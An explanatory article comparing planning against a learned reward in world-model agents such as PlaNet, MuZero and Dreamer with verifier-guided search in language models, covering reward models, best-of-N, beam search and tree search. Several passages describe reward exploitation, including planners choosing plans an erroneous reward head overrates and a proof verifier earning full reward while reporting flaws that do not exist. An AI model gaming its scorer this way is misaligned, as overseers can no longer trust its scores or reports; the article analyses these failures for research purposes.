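# Verifier-guided search in language models compared with planning against a learned reward

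## What does it mean to plan against a learned reward?

Verifier-guided search improves a language model's answers by having one model, the policy, write many candidate answers or reasoning steps and a second model, the verifier, score them. The scores determine which candidates are kept. This resembles an older design from reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses a learned model of its surroundings, or world model, to imagine several courses of action and then takes the one with the highest predicted reward. Both designs choose between options using a learned score, which can be wrong. The similarity raises the question of whether they fail in the same way, and the more philosophical question of what either is aiming at. Most of the vocabulary comes from the world-model agent.

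### States, rewards and world models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, improves its behaviour by acting and receiving numerical feedback. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) describe the standard formalism in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent faces a *state*, a description of the situation, and picks an *action*. The environment returns a new state and a single number, the *reward*. For a simulated robot learning to run, the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints, the action a set of torques, and the reward its forward speed.

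A *policy* gives a probability to each possible action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a run, and the formal problem is to find a policy that maximizes expected return. Many agents give later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so at γ = 0.997, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 74 per cent of its value.

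A *value function* estimates the total reward an agent will receive from a given state onward if it keeps following a certain policy. This is useful in chess, where only the last move brings any reward but some positions are far better than others. A value function estimates how much better they are. The estimate depends on the policy, since one policy will win an endgame that another fails to win.

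A *world model* predicts what follows from an action. Moerland and colleagues define a model as something that lets the agent return to the same state as often as it likes and try a different action from there. The real world doesn't allow this; a robot that has fallen over can't go back to the moment before it fell. Engineers can sometimes write the model by hand, as with the rules of chess, but a world-model agent learns its model from recorded experience. Many such agents predict a compact numerical summary of the situation, called a latent state, instead of the next camera image, because predicting many steps ahead takes much less computation with a summary.

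To plan, an agent must predict the reward for each imagined step as well as the resulting state. The *reward head*, usually a small network, predicts this reward from the latent state. The agent stores past steps with the rewards that the environment gave, and supervised learning trains the reward head to predict those rewards. For one family of agents, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the training error as the squared difference between the predicted and received rewards, $(\hat r_t - r_t)^2$.

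A planner searches for the imagined steps where the predicted reward is highest. Moerland and colleagues count the reward function as part of the model but discuss it only briefly, because it is one extra number and usually easier to learn than the dynamics. Their reasoning is fair for average error, but it doesn't address error at the high-reward steps the planner searches for.

### The planning loop

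Control engineers call the basic procedure model-predictive control. A world-model agent runs it once for every action it takes:

1. Turn the latest observation into a latent state.
2. Propose a set of action sequences, each H steps long. H is the planning horizon.
3. Roll each sequence forward in the world model, which gives a chain of imagined states.
4. Read off the predicted reward at each imagined step, add these up, and add the value function's estimate for the last state in the chain.
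5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence.
6. Observe what happened and start again.

The fourth step contains the score of a plan. In the form that Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, use, with the notation slightly simplified, it is

$$\text{Score}(a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}) \;=\; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r_k \;+\; \gamma^H\, \hat v_H .$$

Here $\hat r_k$ is the reward head's prediction for the k-th imagined step, and $\hat v_H$ is the value function's estimate of all reward after the horizon. The hats mark learned estimates, and every term on the right-hand side has one.

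The final value is there to prevent shortsightedness. A planner that counts only the rewards inside the horizon can choose a plan that leads to disaster one step later. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) varied the horizon's length and found that an agent with a value estimate was much less sensitive to it than agents without one.

The agent plans a whole sequence of actions but takes only the first, because its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they run, and each new observation lets it replan with current information. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for robots in general, in which the robot revises its plan based on what it observes and the revised plan determines its next action.

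### How the designs differ

PlaNet is the simplest case because it has no policy network or value function. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues built it to control simulated bodies from camera images, including a running cheetah, a walker and a cup that has to catch a ball (*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, 2018). To choose an action, PlaNet draws 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from a bell-shaped distribution and scores each by its total predicted reward. It then fits a new distribution to the best 100 and repeats the process for ten rounds in total, scoring 10,000 sequences. The agent takes the average first action of the final distribution, which may differ from the first action of the best-scoring sequence.

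The PlaNet experiments also give some idea of how much performance is lost by planning with a learned model. Hafner and colleagues ran the same planner on the true simulator. On walking, the learned model scored 951 and the simulator 994, and on the cheetah they were about level, at 662 and 656. The gap was wider for spinning an object with a finger (700 against 825). Refining the plans over ten rounds did better on every task than taking the best of 1,000 random action sequences.

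*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which searches with a learned model and was designed to play board games and 57 Atari video games without access to the rules. The model turns past observations into a hidden state. From each hidden state, it predicts a policy and a value. Given a hidden state and a candidate move, it predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The model is trained only to get the rewards, values and policies right, so its hidden states don't have to represent the board.

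On top of this model MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search, a form of tree search that builds up a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time:

- Each simulation starts at the present state and walks down the tree. At every node it takes the action with the highest sum of two numbers: the average result of that action so far, and a bonus. The bonus is large for actions that the policy favours and the search has seldom tried.
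- When the walk reaches a new node, the model computes that node's reward, policy and value.
- The result then travels back up the path and updates the averages along it.

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then picks its real action based on how often the search visited each option. It builds action sequences gradually, extending those that score well, rather than laying out complete sequences in advance as PlaNet does.

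Schrittwieser and colleagues found that more search helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, play kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari, the gains stopped at around 100 simulations, after which performance slipped slightly, presumably, they wrote, because the model was less accurate.

Like PlaNet, TD-MPC2 samples action sequences, but it adds the estimated value of the final state to the predicted rewards. Hansen and colleagues give it five learned parts: an encoder, the latent dynamics, a reward head, a value function and a policy. The policy supplies some of the candidate sequences, and each round of planning starts from the previous solution shifted by one step. The method handled 104 control tasks with the same settings, and a single agent with 317 million parameters learned 80 of them. The survey *World Models* (2026)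 reports that TD-MPC2 beat DreamerV3, described next, by over 40 per cent on average on a benchmark of 17 whole-body tasks for a simulated humanoid. Newt, a 2026 successor, trains one world model with language instructions across hundreds of tasks. According to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Newt still selects actions by the highest predicted return.

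Dreamer uses a similar world model, but during training. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) separates decision-time planning, where the agent searches from its current state before acting, from background planning, where the model generates imagined experience to train a policy. PlaNet, MuZero and TD-MPC2 plan at decision time, while Dreamer plans in the background. Its policy acts inside the world model, the reward head and value function score the imagined states, and training changes the policy to raise those scores. In the real environment, the agent samples an action from the policy "without lookahead planning", as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) write of the third version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. The learned reward still influences these actions because the policy was optimised against it during training.

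The method works well. In the 2019 experiments, Dreamer averaged 823 across 20 visual control tasks, compared with 332 for PlaNet. DreamerV3 later collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. It also addressed a problem relevant to reward heads in general. With random starting weights, the reward head and value function could predict large rewards that did not exist, which delayed learning, so Hafner and colleagues initialized the final layer of each to zero.

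Dreamer 4's reward head was trained on an unusual source, recordings of human play. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the agent to find diamonds in Minecraft using only 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid human players. The rewards came from event records already in the data, with a 1 when the player completed one of 20 tasks and nothing otherwise. The policy first learned to imitate the recordings, then trained against the reward head inside the world model, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour. The agent never acted in the real game during training. In 1,000 test episodes, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90 per cent of the time and an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time, and it obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent. Reaching a diamond takes a human player about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and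 no earlier agent had done it from recordings alone.

The team also trained the world model's dynamics on only half of the training mix, a uniform sample. The other half consisted of sequences in which a player succeeded at a task. They excluded it from dynamics training "to avoid optimistic generations", since a model trained mostly on successes will predict success too often.

The two kinds of planning can be combined. *Dream-MPC* (2026) puts search back into Dreamer. The trained policy proposes an action sequence, and the planner makes noisy copies of it and nudges each one in the direction that raises the predicted rewards and values. The agent then carries out the first action of the best copy. Other recent world models, including *LaLa-World* (2026), have no reward head. They predict only future states and plan towards a goal image, so the score measures closeness to that image. Planning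 against a learned reward is therefore one common design among several, though Hansen and colleagues suggest reading "reward" broadly, as any measure of task completion, including human preferences or the distance to a goal.

### A plan that scores seven and yields two

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an agent compares two plans of three steps each, with no discounting.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Afterwards | Total |
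|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, predicted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Plan A, actual | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Plan B, predicted | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Plan B, actual | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The planner picks plan B, which scored 7 against 5, and actually gets 2. The search found the plan with the highest score, but plan B's score was five points too high, with three points coming from the predicted reward at the third step and two from the final value. Correcting only the reward would have lowered plan B's score to 4, so it would have lost, while correcting only the value would have left the plans tied at 5.

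The false 3 has two possible causes. The reward head may have misjudged a state that the world model predicted correctly. Or the world model may have predicted a state that would not occur, such as a robot hand gripping a cup that would actually slip, and the reward head then scored that predicted state correctly. The score alone doesn't show which part failed.

Replanning can correct errors that show up early, but it may not reveal an error about the end of a plan until the agent gets there. After the first step of plan B, the agent observes a reward of 1, as predicted, and the predicted reward for the rest of the plan is 6. After the second step it observes another 1. The prediction proves wrong only at the third step, when the agent has already given up whatever plan A would have brought.

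If a planner compares only two plans, choosing an overrated one might be bad luck. A planner that scores 10,000 sequences per action has many more chances to find overrated plans, and because it keeps the highest scores, it tends to keep those plans. Researchers call this model exploitation. The PlaNet paper notes that a planner can easily exploit the inaccuracies of a model with no randomness in its transitions.

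### Three quantities that share a name

Much of the imprecise talk about what such agents "want" comes from using one word for three different numbers. Schrittwieser and colleagues use a separate letter for each.

The signal *u* is the number that the environment returns after a real action. It is 0 at the third step of plan B. A planner never has this number for a plan it is still considering.

The predicted reward, *r*, is the reward head's forecast of *u* for one imagined step. In the example, *r* is 3. It has a clean training target, because the agent can look up the reward the environment actually gave.

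The value, *v*, estimates the sum of all future rewards. In the example, it is 2. Its training target relies on estimates because most of those rewards have not been recorded yet. TD-MPC2 builds the target from one received reward plus the value function's own estimate for the next state. Dreamer trains its value function on imagined sequences, so the function largely forecasts what the reward head will output, and errors in the reward head spread into the value. DreamerV3 counters this with a second, smaller training term that uses recorded rewards.

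Designs differ in how much they rely on predicted rewards and how much on value estimates. PlaNet plans on predicted rewards alone. In MuZero's board games, no reward arrives before the final move, so in most positions the search relies almost entirely on the value estimate to judge moves. DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.997. If the reward were the same at every step, those 16 steps would make up only about 5 per cent of the discounted total, and the value function would have to supply the rest.

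So whether "the agent maximises reward" is true of a decision depends on whether "reward" means the reward predicted or the reward received. The agent chose plan B, which maximised predicted reward plus estimated value, but it received less than half the reward that plan A would have given.

### Ends and means

An *end* is something a system pursues for its own sake. When someone takes a bus to visit a friend, the bus is a means and the visit is an end, or at least closer to one. The difference shows when circumstances change. If the bus is cancelled, they take the train, but if the friend is away, they stay at home.

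When the same test is applied to a planner, the result depends on whether its reward head is still being trained. The obvious candidate for the planner's end is reward from the environment, since the formal problem is defined by that reward and training uses the reward head as a means to it. Once the agent has recorded a 0 at the third step of plan B, further training lowers the forecast and the agent stops choosing the plan, much as the traveller gives up on the bus. If developers freeze the reward head, as they do when they finish an agent and deploy it, the agent will choose plan B every time it is in the same situation, collecting 2 where it could have had 5. It is even harder to treat environmental reward as Dreamer 4's end, because its reward head learned from records of what human players achieved, and its policy trained against that head without receiving any reward from the game.

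The search maximises predicted reward, so perhaps predicted reward is the system's goal. But a forecast is a forecast of something, and it seems odd to say that a system pursues one for its own sake. Calling predicted reward the goal is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent tries to bring about whatever its reward head rates highly, or that it tries to make the reward head output high numbers. The standard loop fits only the first reading, because the planner scores every imagined future with its current reward head. Tampering with the reward head in an imagined future therefore doesn't in itself raise that future's score.

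The value estimate looks like the weakest candidate for the planner's ends, since a high value marks a state as good for what it leads to, which is close to the definition of a means. Yet in chess the value estimate guides most of the search. A planner that pursued high-value positions as ends would make the same moves as one that pursued them in order to win, as long as the estimates were accurate. The disagreement over whether AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, has its ends in its value network depends on cases like this.

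An agent's behaviour alone does not show what it is pursuing. Every reading predicts the same action when the three numbers agree. If they differ, as in plan B, the agent follows its score, but it could be pursuing the score itself or pursuing the environment's reward and making a mistake. The reward may also fail to capture the designers' purpose. Hansen and colleagues list misspecified rewards first among their risks, and an agent whose reward head predicted the reward perfectly would still reproduce that kind of error.

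## How does a verifier steer a language model's search?

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a question and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats. If it gets the same question a hundred times, it will usually write a hundred different answers, and on a hard problem a few may be right and the rest wrong. Verifier-guided search uses the language model as its policy and takes advantage of this variety by having a verifier score what the model writes. How well this works depends on what the verifier learned to predict and when the search uses its scores.

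### Learning from right and wrong answers

An outcome reward model scores only finished answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one for grade-school mathematics. They collected 8,500 word problems with known answers, a dataset called GSM8K, and trained the verifier in three stages:

1. Train the policy on the worked solutions, but only for two passes through the data, because longer training makes its answers too alike.
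2. Have the policy write 100 solutions to each training problem, and mark each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train a second model on the marked solutions to predict the probability that a solution is right.

The marking needs no human judgement, but it checks only the last line of each solution. A solution with two errors that cancel out therefore counts as correct, and the verifier learns to score it highly.

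Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the policy and the verifier, and found that a large policy with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They suggest the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse cues to tell a given policy's good solutions from its bad ones, instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

### Scoring the steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so training one requires labels for individual steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to provide these labels. The labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, the team mostly showed labellers solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the verifier had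 to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

To compare whole solutions, the search has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Five steps at 0.95 each give about 0.77, and twenty such steps give about 0.36, so a long solution needs higher step scores to match a short one.

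Human labels are expensive and may not transfer to another policy. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried the labels that Lightman's team had released. The labeled solutions came from OpenAI's GPT-4, while Snell's policy was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and the resulting verifier was easy to exploit, even with simple best-of-N sampling. The team switched to labels generated by the policy itself. The policy writes several continuations of each partial solution, or prefix, and the label is the fraction that reach the correct answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces this approach to a system called Math-Shepherd and credits a later system, OmegaPRM, with using tree search to produce such labels at a larger scale.

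A human labeller judges whether a step is correct and reasonable. The success rate of continuations instead estimates how likely the policy that generated them is to finish correctly from that step, so a verifier trained on these labels is a value function. The same prefix would get a higher label if a stronger policy generated the continuations.

A step can be correct without bringing the solution any closer. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, give the example of a step that restates the problem. They ran the same step-by-step search with scores for step correctness and with scores for future success, using a small mathematics model on five benchmarks. The correctness scores gave 46.0 per cent on average, slightly worse than the 47.9 per cent from a single answer with no search. The future-success scores gave 58.7 per cent. Both verifiers were trained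 on mathematics data, and most of the difference came from other subjects. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the correctness scores gave 77.4 per cent and the future-success scores 80.1 per cent. On science questions, they gave 44.8 and 64.8 per cent respectively.

### Verifiers that write before they score

The verifiers described so far output a number directly. A generative verifier is a language model that writes a critique of the solution before scoring it. In Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues' *Generative Verifiers* (2025), the model then answers whether the solution is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to "Yes". The critique varies from one draw to the next, so the system can write 32 critiques and average their scores.

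A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before scoring a solution, which can help it catch mistakes that an ordinary verifier misses. In one word problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20 per cent off for buying both. The solution overlooked the word "each" and charged $8 for the pair instead of $16. An ordinary verifier gave it a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier worked through the steps, found the mistake and gave it 0.0015. When used to choose among answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the generative verifier raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73 to 93.4 per cent. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, a process reward model that applies the same idea to single steps, writing out its reasons before it labels each one.

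A critique can also be wrong even when its score is right. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a verifier for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Experts graded sample proofs 1, 0.5 or 0, and the verifier's training reward was one minus the absolute difference between its score and theirs. A verifier could therefore get the full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while reporting flaws that did not exist. The team trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

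Meta-verification also made it possible to label proofs without human graders. The verifier writes many critiques of each new proof, and the proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques support. If no critique finds a real flaw, the proof gets a 1. These labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training.

### Exact checkers

An exact checker tests directly whether a solution has the required property. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. A program can likewise compare a final answer with a known one. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests whether each piece of a program returns the declared type of data, and describes these tests as "checked rather than predicted". Lean applies the same rules to every proof, but a learned verifier generalizes from examples, so it can be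 wrong about a solution unlike any it has seen.

With an exact checker, repeated sampling succeeds whenever at least one answer is correct. If the policy solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, N independent answers include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.95^N, which is 56 per cent for N = 16 and over 99 per cent for N = 100. A learned verifier choosing from the same answers can at best match these figures.

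Exact checkers also have limits. Comparing final answers requires an answer key, which nobody has for an open problem, and Lean can check only formal proofs. An exact checker may also test the wrong property, since, as Shao and colleagues point out, a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Lean can reject an invalid step, but it doesn't show which of two valid steps is more likely to lead to a finished proof, so a search that ends in an exact check may still need a learned value function to choose between them.

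Training can also combine the two kinds of verifier. *LeanPRM* uses Lean to label the steps, then uses those labels to train a verifier that takes only ordinary language as input. Although the labels come from an exact checker, the resulting verifier is learned and can make mistakes.

### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest search uses the verifier once, at the end:

1. Draw N complete answers from the policy, independently of each other.
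2. Score each one.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

A common variant of best-of-N adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions end in 42, with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and one ends in 36, with a score of 0.9. Plain best-of-N returns 36, but the weighted version returns 42 because its scores total 1.3. Snell and colleagues use the weighted version, while Lightman and colleagues found that it made no noticeable difference.

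Best-of-N can only choose among the N answers that the policy generates, so it can raise an answer's probability at most N-fold. With N = 16, an answer that the policy generates once in a million attempts is selected at most 16 times in a million, however high its score.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved two bounds on the overall change. One concerns the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write π for the policy and π_N for the distribution of answers that best-of-N returns. The divergence is the average of log(π_N(y)/π(y)) over the returned answers y, and it satisfies

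$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) \;\le\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. Beirami and colleagues showed that the right-hand side is only an upper bound on the divergence, whereas earlier papers had treated it as the exact value.

The other bound is on the win rate, the probability that a best-of-N answer scores higher than a single fresh answer from the policy, with ties counting as half. The win rate is at most N/(N+1). If we draw N+1 answers and set one aside as the policy's, each is equally likely to score highest when there are no ties, so the policy's answer scores highest with probability 1/(N+1). Ties bring the win rate below the bound.

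| N | Divergence, at most | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 99% |
| 1,860 | 6.53 nats | 99.9% |

Both bounds are nearly exact when each answer is improbable, as with long solutions, and N is not too large. They can be loose when the policy can produce only a few answers. If it can produce only two, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats and the win rate never exceeds 75 per cent, however large N is.

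This calculation uses the verifier's own scores to decide which answer wins. A verifier that scored answers at random would also give a win rate of 94 per cent at N = 16, but the answers would be no more correct than without the search. The bound therefore describes how strongly the search selects for high scores, and the verifier determines how much of that selection serves the true objective.

### Beam search

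If a solution goes wrong in its second line, best-of-N still pays for the rest of it. Beam search uses step scores to drop weak prefixes early. In the version that Snell and colleagues describe, N is the number of candidates in each round and w the number that survive:

1. Draw N first steps from the policy.
2. Score each prefix.
3. Keep the w prefixes with the highest scores and discard the others.
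4. Draw N/w next steps for each survivor, which makes N prefixes again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the solutions are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

With N = 16 and w = 4, each round keeps four prefixes and continues each in four ways.

Best-of-N and greedy step selection are the two extremes of this procedure. If w = N, step 3 discards nothing and each prefix gets a single continuation, so the search produces N independent solutions and chooses among them only at the end, which is best-of-N. If w = 1, only the top-scoring prefix survives each round, which is greedy step selection, and the N final solutions differ only in their last step. Between these extremes, a smaller w makes more use of the verifier early in the search but leaves less variety among the solutions.

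For solutions of equal length, the policy writes N steps per round at every setting, but the verifier's influence on the outcome varies greatly. Greedy selection can make each chosen step up to N times as likely. Over ten steps with N = 16, it can make a solution up to 16^10 (about a trillion) times as likely, compared with at most 16 times for best-of-16. Beam search can therefore reach solutions that the policy would almost never write in one attempt, but it relies on the verifier at every step and never returns to a prefix it has discarded.

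Snell and colleagues also tried a version that looks ahead. Before the verifier scores a step, the policy continues the solution for up to k more steps, always choosing its most likely text. The verifier then scores the end of that continuation, and the step receives that score. This should make the score more accurate, but it takes k+1 times as much compute. With equal compute, it generally did worse than the other methods.

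### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree search keeps the prefixes that beam search would discard, so it can return to them if a promising line later scores poorly. The best-known method is Monte Carlo tree search, which MuZero uses to choose moves. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for language models, where each node is a prefix and each branch is a possible next step. It has the same four stages as MuZero's search: select a prefix, expand it with a next step from the policy, evaluate the result with the verifier, and pass the score back up the path.

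A common selection rule, which unlike MuZero's gives no extra weight to the steps that the policy favours, picks the child y′ of node y with the highest value of

$$v(y') + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n(y)}{n(y')+1}},$$

where v is the average score, n the number of visits and c a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has visited a node 20 times. One child has an average of 0.7 from 15 visits, and another has 0.6 from 4 visits. With c = 1 they come to 1.13 and 1.37, so the search tries the second. With c = 0.1 the order reverses and it stays with the first.

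The drawback is the size of the tree. With four continuations per prefix, the tree has over a million prefixes at a depth of ten steps. A search with a limited budget tends to use it up on the opening steps and leave the policy to write the rest in one pass without guidance. Xu and colleagues propose width-limited tree search, which allows at most W prefixes at each depth. Once a depth is full, the search can extend only prefixes at that depth or deeper. The number of prefixes then grows in proportion to the length of the solution, and the search can still move between branches at the depths that remain open.

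### Sampling with backtracking

The methods above look for the highest score. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, start from a different aim, which is to draw answers with the right probabilities. Their target distribution is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi(y)\,\tau(y),$$

where π(y) is the policy's probability of writing answer y and τ(y) is a score for the finished answer. If τ is 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others, the target is what the policy would write if one simply threw away its incorrect answers. It keeps the variety of the policy's correct answers, while a search for the maximum would return whichever one scores highest.

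The true value V*(prefix) is the average final score when the policy continues from that prefix. A sampler that chooses each next step with probability proportional to π(step) × V*(new prefix) reproduces the target exactly. A learned value function V̂ has errors, and even small errors add up over a long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where a string is correct if it contains no *c*. Suppose V̂ overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a few per cent. The sampler then picks *a* slightly too often at each position, and the distance from the target grows at least in proportion to the square root of the length, until the output barely resembles the target.

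Their algorithm, VGB, can also erase steps. It moves through the tree of prefixes at random, and at each move it stays put with probability one half. Otherwise it either removes the last step or adds a new one, with probabilities in proportion to these weights:

- removing the last step: V̂(current prefix)
- adding a given next step: π(step) × V̂(prefix with that step)

Suppose the current prefix has an estimated value of 0.2, and the policy gives equal probability to two next steps, which lead to prefixes with values of 0.3 and 0.1. The weights are 0.2 for going back and 0.15 and 0.05 for the two steps forward, so when the algorithm moves, it goes back half the time. The same holds whenever the values are consistent, because a prefix's value is then the average of the values that follow it. The algorithm goes back more often when V̂ rates a prefix above that average. If V̂ had rated the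 current prefix at 0.6, the weight for going back would be 0.6 against a total of 0.2 for going forward, and three quarters of the algorithm's moves from that prefix would go back.

In the long run, the walk spends time at each node in proportion to the total weight of the branches that touch it. A finished answer touches only one branch, whose weight is π(y) times the answer's own score, so errors in the values of unfinished prefixes don't affect that weight. If an exact checker scores the finished answers, the walk therefore reaches them with exactly the target probabilities, even if the value function that guided it is somewhat wrong. Without an exact final score, the output can't match the target perfectly, but the errors still don't build up with length.

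The walk can take a long time. For an answer of H steps, the number of moves the proof requires grows with H², and the walk may have to be run about H times before it ends on a finished answer. That is feasible for ten paragraph-sized steps but very slow for a thousand tokens. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop as soon as the walk reaches a finished answer, which gives up some of the guarantee. When a small language model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB came closer to the right distribution of lengths than sampling without backtracking did, with an error of 70 compared with 92. There was no clear difference between the two methods on the types of data in the test cases.

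Fadeeva and colleagues use guided sampling that needs less computation and never backtracks. The policy proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with a probability that rises with its scores for correctness and future success. After five rejections, the system picks one of the five steps at random, with higher-scoring steps more likely to be picked. It then chooses the answer by a vote among five solutions written this way. In the benchmark tests described earlier, this method averaged 63.1 per cent, against 59.4 per cent for a score-weighted vote among 25 ordinary solutions, which took about the same amount of text.

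### What the search gains

In early work, Cobbe and colleagues found that using a verifier to choose the best of 100 solutions improved accuracy on GSM8K about as much as making the policy 30 times larger. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small. Accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to about 400, then began to fall.

Lightman and colleagues compared verifiers on 500 MATH problems, with 1,860 candidate solutions for each. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems and the outcome reward model for 72.4 per cent. A majority vote, which returns the most common answer without a verifier, got 69.6 per cent. The two verifiers had different training data, so the team ran a smaller experiment with identical data, and the verifier trained on step labels again did better. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics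 and chemistry, the process reward model scored 72.9 per cent and the outcome reward model 63.8 per cent.

Snell and colleagues compared search methods across computation budgets and levels of problem difficulty. Beam search did much better than best-of-N when the budget was small, and it kept its advantage on fairly hard problems. On easy problems, best-of-N was the safer choice at large budgets. Neither helped much on the hardest fifth, where the policy rarely produces anything correct to select. Choosing the method according to difficulty could match best-of-N with up to four times less computation. On problems that the small model sometimes solved by itself, extra computation of this kind could help it beat a model 14 times larger. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems when the search method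 was tuned to the policy, the verifier and the difficulty.

Xu and colleagues compared the search methods directly using two models, each on four benchmarks of mathematics, code or logic. They paired Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a separately trained process reward model and used Alibaba's Qwen3-14B as its own generative verifier. The table shows average accuracy and how much text the policy generated relative to best-of-N.

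| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Text | Qwen3-14B | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 39.6% | – | 31.5% | – |
| Best-of-N | 54.3% | 100% | 38.8% | 100% |
| Beam search | 56.9% | 69% | 40.7% | 132% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.1% | 430% | 41.2% | 317% |
| Width-limited tree search | 62.4% | 141% | 45.7% | 82% |

Most of the improvement over a single answer comes from best-of-N. Beam search and ordinary tree search add only two or three points, and tree search needs three to four times as much text. The width-limited version of tree search does clearly better, but it is the team's own method.

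DeepSeekMath-V2 applied the approach on a much larger scale, to problems that call for a full proof. Its search works on whole drafts:

1. Write 64 proofs of the problem, and 64 critiques of each.
2. Keep the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. Pair each proof with eight of its critiques, giving preference to those that report flaws.
4. Write one revised proof for each pair, which makes 512 per round, and add these to the pool.
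5. Repeat for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

This resembles beam search over drafts instead of prefixes, except that the verifier's critiques also go back to the policy as instructions for the next draft. The critiques therefore influence both what the policy proposes and which drafts are kept. The same model writes the proofs and the critiques.

Human experts graded the final proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's own scores. The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Every problem it solved completely had a proof that passed all 64 checks. For problems it didn't fully solve, its critiques usually identified the real gaps.

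## Is verifier-guided search planning in the same sense?

Researchers often describe verifier-guided search in reinforcement learning terms, where the state is the text written so far and the action is the next piece of text. In *TDRM* (2025), each action is a single token, while in *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025), it is a whole reasoning step. Either way, most parts of a world-model agent have a counterpart in verifier-guided search.

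| Part | World-model agent | Verifier-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| State | Summary of the agent's situation | The question and the partial solution |
| Action | A set of torques, a move in a game | The next step |
| Transition | The world model predicts the next state | The search appends the step to the text |
| Reward | The reward head scores one imagined step | A verifier scores whether a step, or a finished answer, is correct |
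| Value | The value function estimates all later reward | A verifier estimates whether a prefix will lead to a right answer |
| Proposals | A bell-shaped distribution or a learned policy | The language model |
| Plan | A sequence of actions | A complete answer |

Best-of-N then corresponds to the crudest kind of planning, which samples whole plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score. In the PlaNet experiments, this did worse than refining the plans. It works better for language models because a trained model mostly writes text that might answer the question, whereas PlaNet samples its first plans from a bell curve that contains no information about the task.

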